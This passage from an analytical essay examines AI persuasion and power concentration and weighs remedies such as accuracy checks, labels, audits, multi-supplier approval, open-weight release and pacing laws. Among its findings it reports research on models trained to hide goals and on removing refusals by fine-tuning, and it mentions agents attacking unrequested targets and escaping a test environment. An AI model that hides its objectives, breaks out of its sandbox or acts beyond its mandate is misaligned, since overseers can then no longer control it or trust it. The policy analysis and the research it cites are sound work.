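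A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A chatbot that invents a dying mother to win a vote probably meets the first condition. The fourth condition, harm, is harder to prove because it is unclear what harm a changed vote does, though a regulator could argue that deceiving thousands of voters harms them as a group. A chatbot that presents only true claims for one side of a debate about a rent freeze would probably not meet even the first condition. The ban is therefore better suited to financial scams than to political persuasion, and it doesn't cover making many factual claims, the method that worked best in most experiments.

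Accuracy checks would reduce harm without making AI much less persuasive. The most persuasive combination of methods that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in 2025 moved people by 15.9 points, with six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation. If a checker deleted those claims and each had added the average 0.30 points, the loss would be:

6.75 × 0.30 ≈ 2 points

The chatbot would keep nearly 14 of its 15.9 points. Honest persuaders would therefore lose little by being accurate. But anyone who fears AI's persuasive power itself can't rely on fact-checking to contain it, and a fact-checker can't see which true facts a chatbot left out.

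Disclosure labels have not reduced persuasion in experiments either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted participants' views on the policies by about 9.7 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

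A label can still make persuasion fairer. If a chatbot discloses that it works for a campaign, listeners know to expect a one-sided case, and in Breakey's account that separates open advocacy from manipulation. Such a label might also reduce the chatbot's persuasive effect more than the word "AI" does. ChatGPT lost about a quarter of its persuasive effect when DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that it leaned toward the opposing party, but nobody has shown that a routine notice in small print would do the same.

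None of these measures stops an owner from slanting an assistant. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as ranking AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a source of risk, partly because some could influence "tens or hundreds of millions of users". Outside researchers can detect a slant but can't tell whether anyone intended it. Inspectors inside the company could compare its instructions and training choices with the model's answers. They would also need access to retired models, since a company could otherwise remove the evidence by withdrawing the model, as happened with Grok 3.

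### Competition law and public compute

Competition law works best against mergers. When two firms merge, the concentration index rises by twice the product of their market shares. If Nvidia bought AMD, with 65.5 and 5.0 percent of the AI chips shipped in late 2025, the increase would be:

2 × 65.5 × 5.0 = 655

US agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800, so they would have strong grounds to challenge this one. But Nvidia gained most of its share by selling chips that customers wanted, and US law does not forbid a monopoly earned that way.

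Akimitsu argues that antitrust law can't reach the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain because they are in foreign or state hands. This claim is somewhat too strong, since authorities regularly fine foreign companies that sell in their markets. But no American or European court could easily order the breakup of TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and a breakup wouldn't create a second company with TSMC's skills. Akimitsu concludes that governments must rely on export controls and on industrial policy to pay for new capacity.

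Some evidence for industrial policy is encouraging, since Akimitsu found that refining was more concentrated than deposits for every mineral with reported reserves. Gallium has no deposits of its own, and refiners extract traces of it from aluminum ore, which many countries have. Other countries could therefore erode China's near-monopoly by building refineries, though a government would have to subsidize them for years while China could undercut their prices.

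Public compute is a more direct response to B1. Governments build computers that universities, small companies and public agencies can use instead of renting from the large technology firms. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. That is about 0.03 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and about half a percent of what Colossus 2 had in November 2026, which is too little to train a rival to the newest models.

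Public compute can still be useful for checking models. Auditing a model for political slant takes thousands of conversations, which cost very little compared with a training run. Public compute can therefore help break A4 and B5, even if it does almost nothing to B1.

### Wider ownership of AI capital

If AI moves income from workers to owners, governments could make more people owners, for example by creating a public investment fund or giving every citizen shares. A public fund that owned about 11 percent of the capital would bring in as much as the 11 percent tax in the earlier example, and it would also gain if the companies became more valuable.

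Norway's oil fund shows that a government can do this on a large scale, but residents may receive the income only as long as politicians agree to pay it. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, and in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depended on the annual budget like any other spending.

Wider ownership helps with the loss of income in B3 more than with the loss of leverage. Shares can carry votes, but someone with a millionth of a company has almost no influence over it, and many people would sell their shares when they needed cash. A public fund could vote as a block and make executives listen. But whoever controlled the fund, possibly the head of government, would gain influence over the AI companies.

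### Rules, audits and shared access

Existing checks on power depend partly on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues want to build substitutes for these people into AI systems and the institutions that use them. AI developers and governments would first agree on rules for legitimate use, covering military operations, cyberattacks, AI research and general strategic advice. Developers would then enforce the rules technically and audit their systems for hidden loyalties. They would also share their best models with several institutions, so that no small group had exclusive access. Governments would oversee frontier developers, adopt principles for their own use of AI and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

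Some evidence suggests that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, failed. This supports giving auditors that access, but the test case was fairly simple. A company's leader who wanted to hide a loyalty in a model could use the company's best AI to do it and could decide what the auditors saw.

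Using several suppliers helps only if the systems check one another. If each supplier's AI has an independent 5 percent chance of having a secret loyalty, the effect of using three suppliers depends on how many disloyal systems an attack requires.

| Arrangement | Chance that an attack is possible |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 5% |
| Three suppliers, and two must agree before anything happens | 0.7% |
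| Three suppliers, and any one can act alone | 14.3% |

An army that ran its drones on one company's AI, its ships on another's and its communications on a third's would be less safe than with a single supplier if control of any one of those forces were enough for a coup, because compromising any of the three systems would suffice. The rule should therefore be that systems from different suppliers must approve the same dangerous action. This would protect less if one supplier had trained its model on another's answers, because both systems would then be more likely to be compromised together.

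Giving a legislature or a court the same AI as the president helps them spot bad advice or an illegal plan, but each new institution is another place from which someone could steal the model. Giving them access through a monitored service is safer than handing over copies, but the developer can then switch the service off.

### Whether to publish powerful models

Open-weight release removes this central control. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can raise its price, withdraw it from a disfavored group or secretly change its answers for everyone at once. A residents' group could use the model to campaign against the AI industry, and a legislator's staff could use it to check a government supplier's forecast. Open models also let trailing developers build on the work of leading ones, which weakens B2. No other safeguard spreads capability so widely without needing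 continued permission from a company or government.

The case against release is that the developer can no longer stop misuse. Dalmiere and colleagues trained a Llama model further to overcome its refusal to write persuasively, and a criminal could do the same. OpenAI could catch the Russian and Iranian influence operations only because they used ChatGPT. A developer can also correct a mistake in its own service, but it can't recall a published model.

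For persuasion, the benefits of openness probably outweigh these drawbacks. A better model is only modestly more persuasive, and campaigns have more trouble finding willing listeners than finding arguments. An open model therefore gives a propagandist little extra reach, while it helps groups that a company might refuse to serve. The exception is fraud aimed at individuals, because a scammer needs to convince only a few people and gains a lot from a cheap chatbot that can keep a conversation going.

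The balance changes for models that could help someone build a biological weapon. Wide access to such a model doesn't give potential victims a matching defense, and one user could do enormous damage. Cyberattacks are in between, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. A developer could give them access some months before publishing the model. A delay would not help much with a weapon that people couldn't defend against however long they prepared.

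Even complete openness would not make power equal, because whoever owns more chips can run more copies of a published model. That advantage would matter most if AI did most research or fought wars.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

The conflict between slowing AI and protecting incumbents became practical in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress because AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and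 would need government support.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a wider power to pace development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. The government could also block a model's release or its use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

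Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also said it would try a 14-day waiting period.

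These measures may buy less time than they appear to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the median delays:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
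| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |

The training delay does so little because the company's other research continues. All these estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer waiting period would start in January 2027 and cover every improvement. Lifland thinks making AI safe could require many years of slowdown, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China.

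### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company must show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

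They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it would leave out much of what matters for persuasion. GPT-4o's gain in persuasiveness between versions apparently came from post-training, and companies usually measure perplexity before post-training begins, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more persuasive.

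### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic. Other firms would adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already uses, at a time when it was leading the race and preparing to go public. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because those on ordinary salaries, working beside far better paid employees, would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf adds that bank supervisors are an imperfect precedent because banks accept them only under government orders and the threat of heavy fines.

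This worry has some historical support. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, approved no new major carriers in 40 years. An AI regulator with the discretion to reject any model might treat newcomers the same way. That discretion would matter more than the cost of complying with its rules. If a frontier model costs $10 billion to develop, $100 million of testing adds only 1 percent, but a newcomer can't raise the $10 billion if investors fear that the regulator will block the model.

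The companies strengthened these suspicions by asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. A lawsuit had already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of an illegal agreement that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

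The best reply is that a race can concentrate power too. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage grows fastest when nothing restrains it. A waiting period restrains whoever has the most capable new model, usually the leader, and gives followers time to catch up. It limits only the model's use in research, so the company could still sell access during the wait, whereas secret, exclusive use makes a coup more plausible. Without a common rule, only careful companies put themselves at a disadvantage by pausing. Constantin reports that OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September, when an agent broke out of its test environment, and that the company described the competitive disadvantage as real.

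Amodei's November proposals also answer part of Karpf's objection, since they would make the evaluators and tests mandatory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company that wanted only to keep out competitors would have little reason to ask for either. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but thinks Anthropic's standards remain inadequate and its strategy speeds up the race.

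Companies that agree among themselves to delay new products are doing what cartels do, even if their reasons are good. If a law sets the delay, they don't need to agree, so the case for a broad antitrust exemption mostly disappears. They may also need less protection for ordinary safety work than they claim. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law already gives them several ways to collaborate on it. OpenAI itself says in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, which is a good reason to let a public body decide when to restrict competition.

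If only the United States slowed down, it could also lose some of its lead over China. DeepSeek's researchers estimate that China is three to six months behind, so a two-month American delay could use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down too. They probably would slow down somewhat, because they learn from American models and would still be short of chips. But a delay of several years would need China's agreement, as Lifland argues, because without it an autocracy might take the lead.

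### Who controls the government's controls

Only a government can make AI companies accept rules they dislike, but the White House did not try to do so in its accord of September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A voluntary promise is least reliable when breaking it would be most profitable. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with giving the government power to block models, but still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

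nonplus estimates that more than half of the risk of extreme power concentration comes from routes that include a head of government. A president with the power to block models could use it against a company that refused to help with illegal surveillance, and approve a more obedient rival's models. The official reason would be safety, and much of the evidence might be secret. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, but Lifland replies that contested judgments are unavoidable because nobody can yet measure these risks reliably.

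The danger depends on which powers the government gets. Inspectors with full access but no authority to give orders would provide a president with information, which could still be abused but wouldn't be enough to build a loyal army. The power to block a model is more dangerous because a president could use it to punish or favor companies. The power to direct what companies build is the most dangerous because a president could order them to build AI systems loyal to him or her personally. A law could let the government inspect and block models without letting it direct what companies build. It could also require the government to publish a reason for each decision, allow quick appeals to a court, and send the inspectors' findings to the legislature as well as the president.

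These limits would slow the government down in an emergency. If a model were already attacking other computers, a regulator could not wait three months for a judge. Regulators in other fields handle this with temporary orders that expire unless a court renews them, and an AI regulator could do the same. But such an order would protect people only if the court could judge the evidence itself. If the court had to ask the president's experts, or the company's own AI, whether a model was dangerous, its approval would be little check on the decision.
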